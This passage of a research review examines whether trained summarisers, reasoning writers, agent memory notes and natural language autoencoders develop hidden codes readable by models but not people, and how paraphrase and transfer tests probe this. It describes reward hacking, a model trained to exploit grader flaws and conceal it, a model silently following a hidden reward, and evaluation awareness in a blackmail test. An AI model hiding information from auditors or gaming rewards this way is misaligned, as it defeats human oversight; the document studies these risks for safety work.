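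In *Cmprsr*, Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025) let their compressor rewrite text freely. They first rewarded it when another model could answer questions from the compressed text. The compressor didn't know the questions, and it learned to list many possible answers instead of compressing the passage. Anyone could spot this, as they could the frame filling. The researchers then switched to a reward based on the probability that the other model, given only the compressed version, assigned to a summary of the original text. A summary is longer than an answer, so it is harder to cover with a list of guesses.

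The closest modern relative of the Summary Loop is SumOne, a summariser for the long records that AI agents build up as they search the web or write software. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUMONE*, divide the older part of a record into blocks of about 512 tokens and hide half of them. A frozen 9-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family reads the summary and the remaining blocks and tries to restore the hidden ones. A third model then grades each attempt for how much of the content it recovered and how much of what it wrote was correct. The writer, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, receives

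reward = average grade − λ · (summary length / maximum length)

with λ set to 0.1. There is no KL penalty. (*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), which trains a model to summarise a student's answers so that another can predict them, does keep the original model as a reference.)

Zhang and colleagues got better results with the reconstruction reward than by having a model judge the summaries directly. Agents using the summaries scored 0.48 rather than 0.41 on a web-search test and resolved 59% rather than 54% of software problems.

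Grading content instead of exact words also removes one reason to hide information. DuPO's exact-word reward encouraged the writer to convey whether the original said "fast" or "quick", which is unnecessary when only content is graded.

Zhang and colleagues report something close to a test for a hidden code, although they did not look for one. They gave the same summariser to agents built on five models, four of them from outside the Qwen family, and compared its summaries with those each model wrote for itself.

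| Agent model | Software, own summaries | Software, SumOne | Web search, own summaries | Web search, SumOne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

If the summaries had relied on quirks that Qwen models share, the Qwen agent should have gained the most from them. It gained 0.03 and 0.04, and every other model gained at least as much. The comparison is rough, because each model's own summaries set a different baseline and the agents were finishing tasks rather than restoring hidden blocks. It is still evidence against the idea that much of the gain came from a code shared by Qwen models.

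### Readable to models, hard for people

Text that works for other models may still be unreadable to people. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, produced such text without any training. They told models to compress documents for another language model, using the densest words from any human language and replacing phrases with symbols and emoji. One Chinese court judgment became a page of Greek letters, arrows, clipped English and Chinese legal terms. They call the result BabelTele.

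An ordinary fluency check would easily detect BabelTele. Measured with Llama-3-8B, perplexity was 9.6 for the original passages, 11.3 for plain summaries and 177 for BabelTele. University students who read BabelTele answered fewer questions correctly than those who read the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate. The test used only ten passages and thirty questions, and some of the students' difficulty must come from the mix of languages, which few people can read together.

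Other models could generally follow the compressed text too. Six models answered 89% to 94% of questions about long articles correctly from text that GPT-5.4 had compressed, compared with 93% to 97% from the originals. From text that Kimi had compressed, they answered only 69% to 77% correctly, and Kimi itself scored lowest. A private shorthand would have given Kimi an advantage, so its compression had probably just lost information.

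BabelTele illustrates how the steganographic gap depends on the choice of sentinel. The gap is about zero when the sentinel is another capable model, which understands the text as well as the receiver does, but positive when the sentinel is an average student. Freezing a large language model as the reader therefore won't by itself keep a trained compressor's text readable to people, because such a model already understands notation that they struggle with.

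Whether training drifts in that direction seems to depend on how hard it pushes for brevity. Behdin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search*, trained a summariser for LinkedIn's job adverts. The reader is a frozen ranking model that estimates the probability that a job matches a search. The reward is

−KL(ranker's answer from summary ‖ ranker's answer from full text) − w · (summary length / full length)²

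The KL term here compares the ranker's answers and does not limit the summariser's wording. Adverts became 93% shorter, and ranking quality fell by 2%. Leaving the advert out lowered it by 9%.

The summaries remained well-formed English even without a reward for fluency. Behdin and colleagues suggest that this is because the ranker had itself learned from complete job adverts. They also fine-tuned a smaller version of the ranker, once on full adverts and once on summaries, and tested both on summaries. The ranking scores were 0.8786 and 0.8788. Practice at reading the summaries brought almost no benefit, so they probably contained few conventions that a reader had to learn. (Both versions descended from the ranker that had supplied the reward, and may have inherited its responses.)

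With a heavy length penalty, the summariser switched to terse notes. When it cut the text by more than about 95%, the ranking quickly got worse, and Behdin and colleagues think that ordinary vocabulary could no longer hold the necessary information. They had chosen natural language so that people could interpret the summaries. To compress further, they propose rewarding a "more token-efficient language".

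## Reasoning and notes written for a later reader

Several other systems, like LinkedIn's job summariser, train a writer whose reader uses the middle text to complete a task instead of restoring the input. The middle text may be written reasoning that has to lead to an answer, or a note that lets a software agent continue a long job when it no longer has access to its earlier work.

### A narrower incentive

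Let y be the correct answer and z the middle text. The inequality for reconstruction still holds with the answer in place of the input:

I(y; z) ≥ H(y) + E[ log₂ q(y | z) ]

The score now depends only on the answer, so including details of the input that don't affect the answer doesn't improve the score. Suppose the support desk only has to send each message to the right team, and each topic has one team. A code for new and returning customers then no longer helps. If refunds for new customers go to a separate team, the code helps again, but only in notes about refunds.

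There is also less information to hide. Rebuilding a page of text could take thousands of bits, whereas the answer to a four-option question takes at most 2 bits, which two free choices between synonyms can carry. This makes a code easier to fit in, but a writer that has worked out the answer can usually earn the same reward by just writing it down.

### A warning from 2022

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as getting machine-learning models to answer straightforward questions honestly when they know the answer. The usual example is a diamond in a vault. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show, and an added component, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is really happening. If a thief steals the diamond and plays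 the camera a recording of it, the predictor may register the theft, but a reporter trained on human judgements can learn to report what a person watching the video would believe.

The largest group of prizewinning entries proposed training the reporter to be useful to another model. In the most common version, that model has to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, which is a round trip through words. Other entrants gave the additional model a task, such as predicting what the camera would show later.

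The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, posted in March 2022, objects that the reporter could pass on a lot of information by varying the phrasing and syntax of its answers without changing their meaning. The reporter could also encode information in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. The organisers thought such channels were essentially always available, so entries with no defence against them got only an honourable mention.

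As a defence, some entrants proposed stripping out the wording, or asking only questions with a few possible answers, and then requiring all the answers to be consistent. The organisers replied that a reporter could still choose among consistent but unverifiable stories, such as, in the extreme case, claims about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. They regarded this as a substantially stronger assumption, and entries that failed only on that point could win $5,000 to $20,000.

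The post contains arguments but no training runs, and the contest was for methods that would work in the worst case. The objections therefore show that a reporter could use a code, but not how often training would produce one.

### Answering without the question

Language models often do better if they write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. But the question is still in view when the model answers, so it may make little use of what it wrote. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, removed the question. The model reads it and writes some reasoning, and then the same model has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. ("Markovian" describes a process in which the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the reasoning.)

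In the 2026 revision of the paper, the reward for a piece of reasoning c is

R = ln π(answer | c) − ln π₀(answer | c₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and c₀ is the reasoning that the frozen copy writes for the same question. The update includes both the writer's and the reader's gradient terms. Because the writer and the reader are the same network, this is joint training of an especially close kind. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 keeps the reasoning near what the frozen copy would write, and a cap limits it to between 50 and 150 tokens, depending on the task.

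Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and compared it with a version that could still see the question when it answered.

| Accuracy | Before training | From reasoning alone | From reasoning and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Simpler maths problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Science questions | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
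| Exam questions (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Removing the question lowered the average score by 3.6 points, with most of the drop on MMLU. The improvement over the starting model is harder to interpret. That model's 21.4% on MMLU is worse than guessing among four options, so part of the gain probably comes from adapting to an unusual format. Training without the gradient term that improves the reader lowered the average to 62.0%.

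#### Is the penalty enough?

Viteri and colleagues recognise that the writer could work out the answer and hide it in the text. They argue that the KL penalty discourages this, but for a small code the penalty is slight. Take a question with four options, and suppose the frozen copy would begin its reasoning in any of four ways equally often. A writer that matched the opening to the correct option would raise the reader's probability for the right answer from 1/4 to 1, which adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the reward. The KL penalty would be 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. (Training rescales the rewards within each batch, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.)

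Another, stronger argument of theirs is that a hard question takes more computation than the model can do while reading it, and writing out the reasoning supplies the extra steps. The model can't encode an answer in its opening phrase before finding it, and once it has found the answer, it can simply state it. The trained model did so for one sum, writing "The answer is 761" before rambling about how to add numbers.

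#### Can other models use the reasoning?

To check whether Llama had learned to reason in a private code, Viteri and colleagues gave its reasoning on GSM8K to three models that had not trained with it: Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. They measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer. Averaged over three runs, all three improved along with Llama as training went on. GPT-2's improvement is the strongest evidence against a private code, because a model that small and old is unlikely to decode anything elaborate. In a similar test, Mistral was trained to write notes about Wikipedia articles, and its notes became more useful to Llama over the course of training.

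This is good evidence against a wholly private language. If Llama had given ordinary words new meanings, as the translators did with "punk" in the 2019 game, only its own score would have risen. But the test doesn't measure the steganographic gap, because scores can rise together by different amounts. Clear reasoning that also contained a small code would still help all four models.

In the published examples of trained reasoning on maths problems, the answer appears in the text, so an outside model could do well by copying one number. This leaves little incentive to hide the answer, but it doesn't show that the steps leading up to it would make sense to a person. Viteri and colleagues leave studies with human readers to future work.

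The Wikipedia task gives the model more opportunity to use a code. The model reads 200 tokens of an article, writes a note of up to 50 tokens, and then has to predict the article's next 100 tokens from the note. There is no single answer to write down, and the note is too short to hold everything that might help. In the published example, the note starts with a stray phrase, then repeats most of the article's opening under the label "Compressed text". Other notes could still contain a code, though the transfer from Mistral to Llama makes it less likely that a code accounts for most of their usefulness.

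The researchers also damaged the reasoning, for instance by deleting tokens or replacing characters. Across the five question sets, the model that answered from the reasoning alone lost on average 8.9 points more accuracy than the one that could also see the question, so it does depend more on the text. This test can't show whether it depends on the text's meaning or on a hidden code, because random deletions damage both. A rewrite that preserved the meaning would damage only the code.

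An appendix returns to the example of the diamond in the vault and suggests using a person as the reader. The model would earn reward for messages that help the person predict what the camera will show, so it would gain nothing by writing in a code the person couldn't read. But collecting enough human predictions to train on would be slow and expensive.

### Notes an agent writes to itself

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and agents that browse the web or write software soon fill it. One solution is to have the agent write a note, discard most of the earlier text, and continue from the note. Unlike SumOne, which writes for other models, these agents write for themselves, and their reward comes from finishing the task.

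*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to read documents far longer than its context window. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time, together with the question and its current note, then replaces the note with a new one of up to 1,024 tokens. At the end it answers from the question and the final note. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As in GRPO, the advantage is calculated by comparing an attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same question, and it applies to every note written during that attempt. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

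The larger of the two models answered 84% of questions correctly on documents of 56,000 tokens and 71% on documents of 3.5 million tokens, which require about 700 rewrites of the note. Without reinforcement learning, the same note-taking procedure lost much more accuracy as documents got longer. Training evidently changed the notes or how the model used them, but these scores don't show which.

Yu and colleagues also had the trained models summarise long reports and meetings, and these summaries overlapped more with human-written ones than the original models' did. This is mild evidence that the final output stayed in ordinary language, but they did not measure the notes behind the summaries.

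*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) merges the note with the agent's reasoning. At each step the agent writes an "internal state" that sums up what it has learned and plans what to do next, then the system deletes the older material. The agent is rewarded for correct answers, or for buying the right item in a simulated web shop. The reward does not favour short notes, but the agent's memory use stayed nearly constant. After training on pairs of questions, the agent could handle sixteen at once, and it beat a model twice its size while using less than a third of the memory.

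Zhou and colleagues got their best results by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has no training in following instructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also skipped supervised training in the early runs whose output turned to gibberish. The tasks are very different, so this similarity is a reason to look at MEM1's notes but isn't evidence that anything is wrong with them.

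#### A coding agent in use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses the same method to train its commercial coding agent, Composer, to summarise its own work. As Cassano and Rush describe in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, the system asks the agent for a summary when the context reaches a set length. The agent reasons in a scratch space, writes the summary, and then continues from that summary and some basic information about its plan and remaining tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the final reward applies to every token the model produced, including the summaries, so summaries that lead to good outcomes become more likely.

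A carefully written prompt that listed what a summary should contain produced summaries averaging more than 5,000 tokens. In comparison, Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens and halved the error that summarising causes.

Cassano and Rush call the summaries human-readable and print one, from a job that involved getting the video game *Doom* to run on a simulated processor. The summary reduces more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 under headings such as "User goal" and "Errors / fixes". It is dense, but a programmer could follow it. It also openly records that the agent had rewritten part of a program the user had supplied, which a supervisor would want to know. Cassano and Rush give only this example and describe no measurement of readability.

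| System | Who reads the note | What the writer is rewarded for | Length of the note | Check on readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viteri and colleagues | Same model, without the question | Probability of the correct answer | 50 to 150 tokens at most | Three other models on GSM8K, no people |
| MemAgent | Same model, with the question | Correct final answer | 1,024 tokens at most | None reported |
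| MEM1 | Same model, with the task | Success at the task | No reward for brevity | None reported |
| Composer | Same model, with its plan and remaining tasks | Quality of the finished work | About 1,000 tokens on average | One printed example |

All four systems reward the writer while training the reader, so a code could develop between them. But the agents' training signal is very coarse. Composer worked on the *Doom* problem for 170 turns, and a single final reward covers everything in a chain like that. If one synonym helped slightly, the effect would be hard to detect among thousands of other choices, so a code made of small differences in wording would probably develop slowly, if at all.

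Developers can also unintentionally create an incentive to hide information. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, penalises long working, and watches for odd habits during training. At one point the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, visible to anyone reading the code. If a developer penalised something in the summaries that helped the agent finish its work, training would favour recording it in a less visible way. Cursor doesn't report applying any such penalty to summaries.

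### Handing the note to someone else

MemAgent, MEM1 and Cursor's two accounts of Composer report no test for hidden codes in the agent's notes. The natural test is to interrupt the agent just after it writes a note, give the note to an unrelated model or a person, and see whether they can finish the task.

An outside model may do worse with the notes because it is worse at the job, so it is better to compare how much training improved the notes for each reader. Suppose the trained agent finishes 70% of jobs with its new notes and 50% with notes it wrote before training. If an unrelated model goes from 45% with the old notes to 63% with the new ones, outsiders can use nearly all of the improvement. If it stays at 45%, the improvement helps only the agent that wrote the notes.

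A result of the second kind would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove that a code exists, because the trained agent might just be used to a terse layout. Giving outsiders a few example notes paired with the finished work would show whether they could learn the layout quickly, and rewording the notes would show whether the agent depends on their exact phrasing.

At least some of the outsiders should be people, because notes could pass a test that uses only models and still be as hard for a supervisor to follow as BabelTele was for the students. MemAgent would be the easiest to test first, since each task is a question with a known answer and the note is at most a couple of pages long. Testing Composer's notes would require a programmer with access to the same files, but the *Doom* summary already ends with instructions for "the next assistant".

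## Natural language autoencoders: describing a model's activations in words

In 2022, entrants to the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed a round trip in which one model's answers let another guess a third model's activations. A year later, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt wrote a proposal for a similar design, which they called a Consistency Lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who credit it as an independent precursor, built a working version at the AI company Anthropic and published it in May 2026 as the natural language autoencoder, or NLA. (Chalnev arrived at nearly the same method separately, in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.)

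Anthropic uses the middle text, which describes a model's activations, to find out what the model doesn't say. In one simulated safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run it chose not to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned suspecting a test, but a description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions also suggested that a model was aware of being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. An auditor who relies on such descriptions would miss anything the writer put into a hidden code.

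### From a vector to a paragraph and back

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which its layers revise in turn. The list after a given layer is the activation at that layer. It reflects what the model has computed from the text so far, including information that never appears in its reply.

Nobody can read an activation directly, so nobody can check a description of one as a bilingual person checks a translation. The reconstruction score takes the place of that check. Training uses three copies of the same language model. The target stays fixed and supplies the activations, while the other two become the writer and the reader. One trip has four steps:

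1. The target reads a passage, and the system records its activation h at one token. For the three Claude models in the main evaluations, it uses a layer two-thirds of the way through.
2. The writer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the system inserts h there after rescaling it.
3. The writer produces a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
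4. The reader, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, processes z. A learned formula converts its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of h.

The writer never sees the passage, and the reader sees only the description. The loss and the fraction of variance explained are

L = E[ ‖h − reader(z)‖² ]

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reader's error is 0.24, the FVE is 0.7. The system first scales every activation to the same length, so the score depends on the vector's direction.

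Natural language autoencoder training uses both terms of the gradient, including the one that back-translation drops. The reader learns by regression, taking one gradient step per batch on the squared error, and the writer learns by reinforcement learning (GRPO for the open models).

Natural language autoencoders meet the first condition for a hidden code almost by definition. A paragraph can't state thousands of continuous numbers exactly, so the reconstruction always has some error, and the model that writes the description can always score better by including more information about the activations.

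### A writer that starts by guessing

Plain copies of the target model make poor starting points. The writer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so at first it produces nonsense. The early runs that decayed into garbled text started this way. A KL penalty alone would be an odd remedy, because it keeps the writer close to its initial behavior, which here is producing nonsense.

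Fraser-Taliente and colleagues responded with a warm start, a round of supervised training on descriptions that another model had written. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. They asked for the four or five features that matter most for predicting the next words, in at most 150 to 200 words, with the last feature describing the very end of the passage. The writer then learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reader learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

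One passage, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off mid-title at "Annals of the Jos". The summary describes the formal style of a historical chronicle and the events due to come next, and ends with the need to complete the unfinished name.

Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the text alone, so they are guesses about what the target's activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit the problem by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations, since ordinary text has no assistant character whose motives Opus might try to guess. Another experiment began training from false descriptions to test how much of a bad start survives later training.

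The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. At the end of training, the descriptions still have the style of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs and bold headings. *Some observations about NLA explanations* finds that the style also persists in the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Almost all of that NLA's descriptions have three parts: the kind of document, a quotation from nearby text, and a remark on the final token.

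That last remark contributes the most to the reconstruction. Removing the final paragraph of a Gemma description damages the reconstruction far more than removing the other two together. So a good part of the score comes from openly repeating a word that anyone with the passage already knows, which doesn't give an auditor the information they want.

### Limits on wording and length

After the warm start, the writer's reward is

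reward = −log(error) − β · KL(writer ‖ warm-started writer)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the KL penalty kept the descriptions fluent. They also kept descriptions under 500 tokens and took activations from longer passages, because if the writer could reproduce the whole passage, the reader could recover the activation by rereading it. Some descriptions still quote whole sentences from the passage.

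An outside reproduction, ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, is published with its exact settings, which may differ from Anthropic's. The target is an open model with 27 billion parameters, and each of its activations has 5,120 numbers. The writer produces eight descriptions of each activation, β is 0.01, and each token beyond 192 reduces the reward by 0.01. This penalty makes 192 tokens almost a fixed limit, because the reconstruction reward rose only from −0.123 at step 100 to −0.101 at step 590, and two extra tokens would have cancelled nearly all of that gain.

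*NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* charges for every token instead, using NLAs for the smaller Qwen3-8B. All the runs lasted 250 steps.

| Cost per token | Length of descriptions | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28% shorter | +0.007 |
| 0.002 | about 40% shorter | −0.015 |

With a cost of 0.03, the writer usually gave only the last few words of the passage, and occasionally nothing at all.

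The results with mild penalties show how much spare capacity an ordinary description has. A 500-token text with one free choice between two synonyms every ten tokens has 50 bits of it, far more than a code for a few important facts would need. But the results are also mildly reassuring, because if the writer had been filling all that capacity with coded information, cutting more than a quarter of the text should have reduced accuracy somewhat. The post does not test for codes, though, and the writer could in principle have encoded information more efficiently in the shorter descriptions.

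### What improves and what gets worse

The FVE is 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and rises to 0.6–0.8 during reinforcement learning. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, which documents the released writer for another open model, reports an FVE of 0.752 on that writer's training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. The record that ceselder published has a similar shape, with an FVE of 53.0% before reinforcement learning, 65.7% after ten steps, 72.6% after a hundred and 77.5% after 590. Such a curve has no obvious point at which the writer stops being rewarded for finding new ways to help the reader.

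A higher FVE could come from better descriptions or from a code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions became more useful to a separate grader. They set up five prediction tasks in which they could tell what information the activation should contain, and had the grader work from the descriptions. Scores rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Like the outside models' gains in the experiments by Viteri and colleagues, this is evidence that the improvement did not come entirely from a private code.

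Some of the gains are small, however. On a classification task, the score for the Opus descriptions rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers suggest that the activation may lack the relevant information, the test may be noisy, or some information may be hard to put into words. The FVE and the task scores also rank the models differently. The NLA for Opus had the lowest FVE of the three and did best on four of the five tasks, though the targets differ too much for a clean comparison.

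Meanwhile, the writing gets steadily worse. This did not surprise Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, because the reward does not favour good prose and the KL penalty only slows the decline.

#### The logarithm in the reward

Part of the damage may come from the logarithm. The researchers added it because a few activations of Gemma 3 27B were far longer than the rest and produced huge errors. Once they scaled all vectors to the same length, the logarithm was no longer needed. In informal experiments without it, training was slower and one group of test scores fell slightly, but the descriptions were substantially better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

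They don't explain why, but the arithmetic suggests a reason. Cutting an error of 0.30 by a tenth raises the plain reward by 0.03 and the logarithmic one by 0.105. As the error falls, each further cut of a tenth adds less to the plain reward but the same amount to the logarithmic one. The KL penalty for a given change in wording also stays the same, so late in training a small improvement can more easily outweigh the penalty for an odd phrase if the reward is logarithmic. The difference between the two rewards would matter less with GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group.

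AlexWortega's *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, a hobby reproduction, reports a more drastic effect on a very small model. In every run with the plain logarithmic reward, the text collapsed into a stock template beginning with something like "Immediate semantic expectations", but the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose from 0.353 to 0.40. These runs had a warm start, so a warm start doesn't guarantee sensible text.

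AlexWortega's explanation is that the reader memorised the template. Memorisation can't fully explain the result, because if the text were identical for every activation, the reader could only guess the average, which gives an FVE of zero. The descriptions must still have varied with the input, either in the words that filled the template or in something less visible. Adding a second reward, for reconstructions that fit their own activation better than the other activations in the batch, avoided the collapse and gave an FVE of 0.382. The experiment is weak evidence, since it used one small model with little training data, but it is another case in which the score rose while the text got worse.

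### Rewording the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested directly for a hidden code by rewriting descriptions from different stages of training in several ways and measuring how far the FVE fell. The last column is this report's inference about what each rewrite could detect.

| Rewrite | Effect on FVE | Code it could disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the bullet points | Small drop | One based on the order of points |
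| Paraphrasing | Small drop | One based on synonyms or sentence structure |
| Translating into French | Small drop | One based on English wording or punctuation |
| Making the text coherent | Substantial drop | One based on odd or contradictory claims |
| Summarising in two or three sentences | Substantial drop | One based on which minor claims appear |

For the rewrites that preserve meaning, the gap between original and rewritten text did not widen during training. It should have widened if the writer and reader were gradually building a code. The small drops can also be explained without a code, because the reader had trained on the writer's own style, and any unfamiliar phrasing, especially French, might make it slightly less accurate.

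Few of the systems in the earlier cases faced a test this direct. It answers one of the Alignment Research Center's two objections from 2022, which concerned phrasing and syntax, because these rewrites change both and the reader performs almost as well.

The test doesn't fully address the other objection, which concerned arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. Suppose the writer at the support desk is allowed to add a remark about the weather, and mentions rain for new customers and sunshine for returning ones. A paraphrase turns "It was raining" into "The weather was wet", and a French translation also says that it was raining. The reader can still tell which kind of customer wrote, while a person is misled about the weather. Rewriting doesn't remove the code because the code is in the choice of claim, which stays the same when the meaning is preserved.

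NLA descriptions contain many stray claims that could work this way. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a man and a carrot, one description included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" as if it came from the text, though the prompt didn't mention a jacket. The line may be noise or a fair way of suggesting light amateur verse, or it could have a meaning that only the reader has learned.

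#### The two rewrites that cost a lot

The rewrite for coherence removes contradictory claims, so it is the most likely in the table to break a code of this kind. It lowered the FVE substantially, and the gap may also have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count this as clear evidence of steganography, because removing claims also removes information, as a shorter summary would.

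That interpretation is reasonable. Suppose a description calls a passage a novel in one paragraph and a memoir in the next. A careful editor would pick one, but the reader can infer from the contradiction that the activation lies somewhere between the two, as a person could. The drop in FVE still fits both explanations, and distinguishing them would require different rewrites. An experimenter could swap each false claim for another equally false and equally close to the topic, such as a red scarf for the white jacket. If the details don't matter, the reader should do about as well as before.

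#### Small facts in a large vector

The FVE averages over the whole activation, which limits what the test can show about any single fact. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* notes that a model's awareness of being tested may take up only a small part of the activation, even though it is one of the things people most want to know about.

Suppose a yes-or-no fact accounts for half a percent of the variance, and the writer conveys it entirely through a choice of synonym. If a paraphrase scrambled that choice, the reader would get the fact wrong half the time. Each wrong answer would miss by twice as much as guessing the average, so its squared error would be four times as large. Averaged over right and wrong answers, the squared error would be twice what guessing the average would give, and the FVE would fall by 0.01. That would look like the small drop that any change of style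 produces. The finding that rewrites lower the FVE only slightly therefore rules out a code that carries much of the reconstruction, but it is weaker evidence against a code for one sensitive fact. A sharper test would measure how well the reader recovers that fact before and after a paraphrase.

### False claims and what the reader does with them

Many of the individual claims in the descriptions are false. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary passages and had Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims, judge whether the passage supported them, and sort them by how specific they were. (Haiku sometimes got this wrong.)

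The descriptions were most often correct about the theme of a passage and less reliable on specific details. For a text on Korean history, the description correctly gave the topic as records of the Joseon dynasty, but it also named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Most false claims were close to the subject of the passage.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the FVE doubled. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning directly rewards fabrication. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than single details.

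They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Removing true claims did more harm than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the passage did more harm than removing unrelated ones. If false claims mainly carried a code, removing them should have done more harm than removing true ones. We would expect the second result if the reader uses claims for their ordinary associations, since a wrong chronicle from the right dynasty still points to Korean history.

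Both trends are noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reader only weakly useful for judging single claims. The method can also miss codes in two ways. Deleting one claim may have little effect if several claims carry the same information. True claims can also be part of a code if the writer chooses which ones to mention according to a pattern that the reader has learned.

#### Editing the meaning

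A different experiment shows that the overt meaning does matter to the reader. A system prompt tells Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asks for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and passed both versions through the reader:

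Δ = reader(edited description) − reader(original description)

They then added a scaled version of Δ to the target's own activation at a single token. Opus gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. A similar edit that replaced the rabbit in the carrot couplet with a mouse changed the rhyme about half the time.

The researchers chose these edits for what the words mean in English, and the model's behaviour changed in the direction expected from those meanings. A reader that had learned to ignore the ordinary meaning and use only a hidden code would not have produced a useful Δ. But the experiment can't rule out a reader that uses both the ordinary meaning and a code, because the edits change only the meaning.

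The descriptions also broadly agree with the features found by sparse autoencoders, an older tool that splits an activation into a weighted list of learned features, many of which match a recognisable concept. This agreement is more informative because sparse autoencoders are trained separately from the writer, so their features don't depend on its conventions. But these concepts tend to be broader than the NLA's claims, so they can't confirm the details.

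### Three copies of one model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that with enough optimisation pressure it "seems likely" that training would eventually degenerate into steganography, although they had not seen this in their runs. They credit the warm start with avoiding it early on. The possible failures they list include openly unreadable text and text that is "only seemingly interpretable", which is a hidden code in the sense used here.

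The shape of the FVE curve makes their expectation plausible. Early in training, the writer can improve a lot by being more accurate. Once the description includes the easy facts, many small gains remain, and some may be easier to get through a convention with the reader than through a better sentence. This is still a prediction, and nobody knows how much training it would take.

Another objection is that the target, the writer and the reader begin as copies of the same model, so they share its associations. If that model associates a phrase with an idea that no human would connect to it, the writer and reader already have a code for the idea, and training only has to strengthen it. In the worst case, an unnecessary adjective in the description could stand for a dangerous intention in the target, and an auditor would not notice it even though the reconstruction score was excellent.

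The weak version of the objection is that shared associations make codes easier to find. It assumes only ordinary training and is hard to dispute in principle. The strong version is that a target that tends to hide certain information passes that tendency on to its copies. Rewarding the writer for a complete description partly counteracts this, because leaving the information out would lower the score. However, the writer could still use a code to convey the information to the reader while hiding it from people.

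One result bears on the strong version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built both the writer and the reader from a variant of Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study by their co-author Samuel Marks and others. The variant had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. The writer's descriptions nevertheless came to mention the flaws openly, sometimes naming the fictitious study from which the model had learned about them. According to Anthropic, an automated auditor identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with access to the descriptions, and in less than 3% without them.

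The copies evidently did not inherit a reliable habit of concealment. But the target had learned to hide its motive from users, which is a much narrower skill than keeping it out of descriptions of its own activations. And the auditor still failed in most attempts, for whatever reason.

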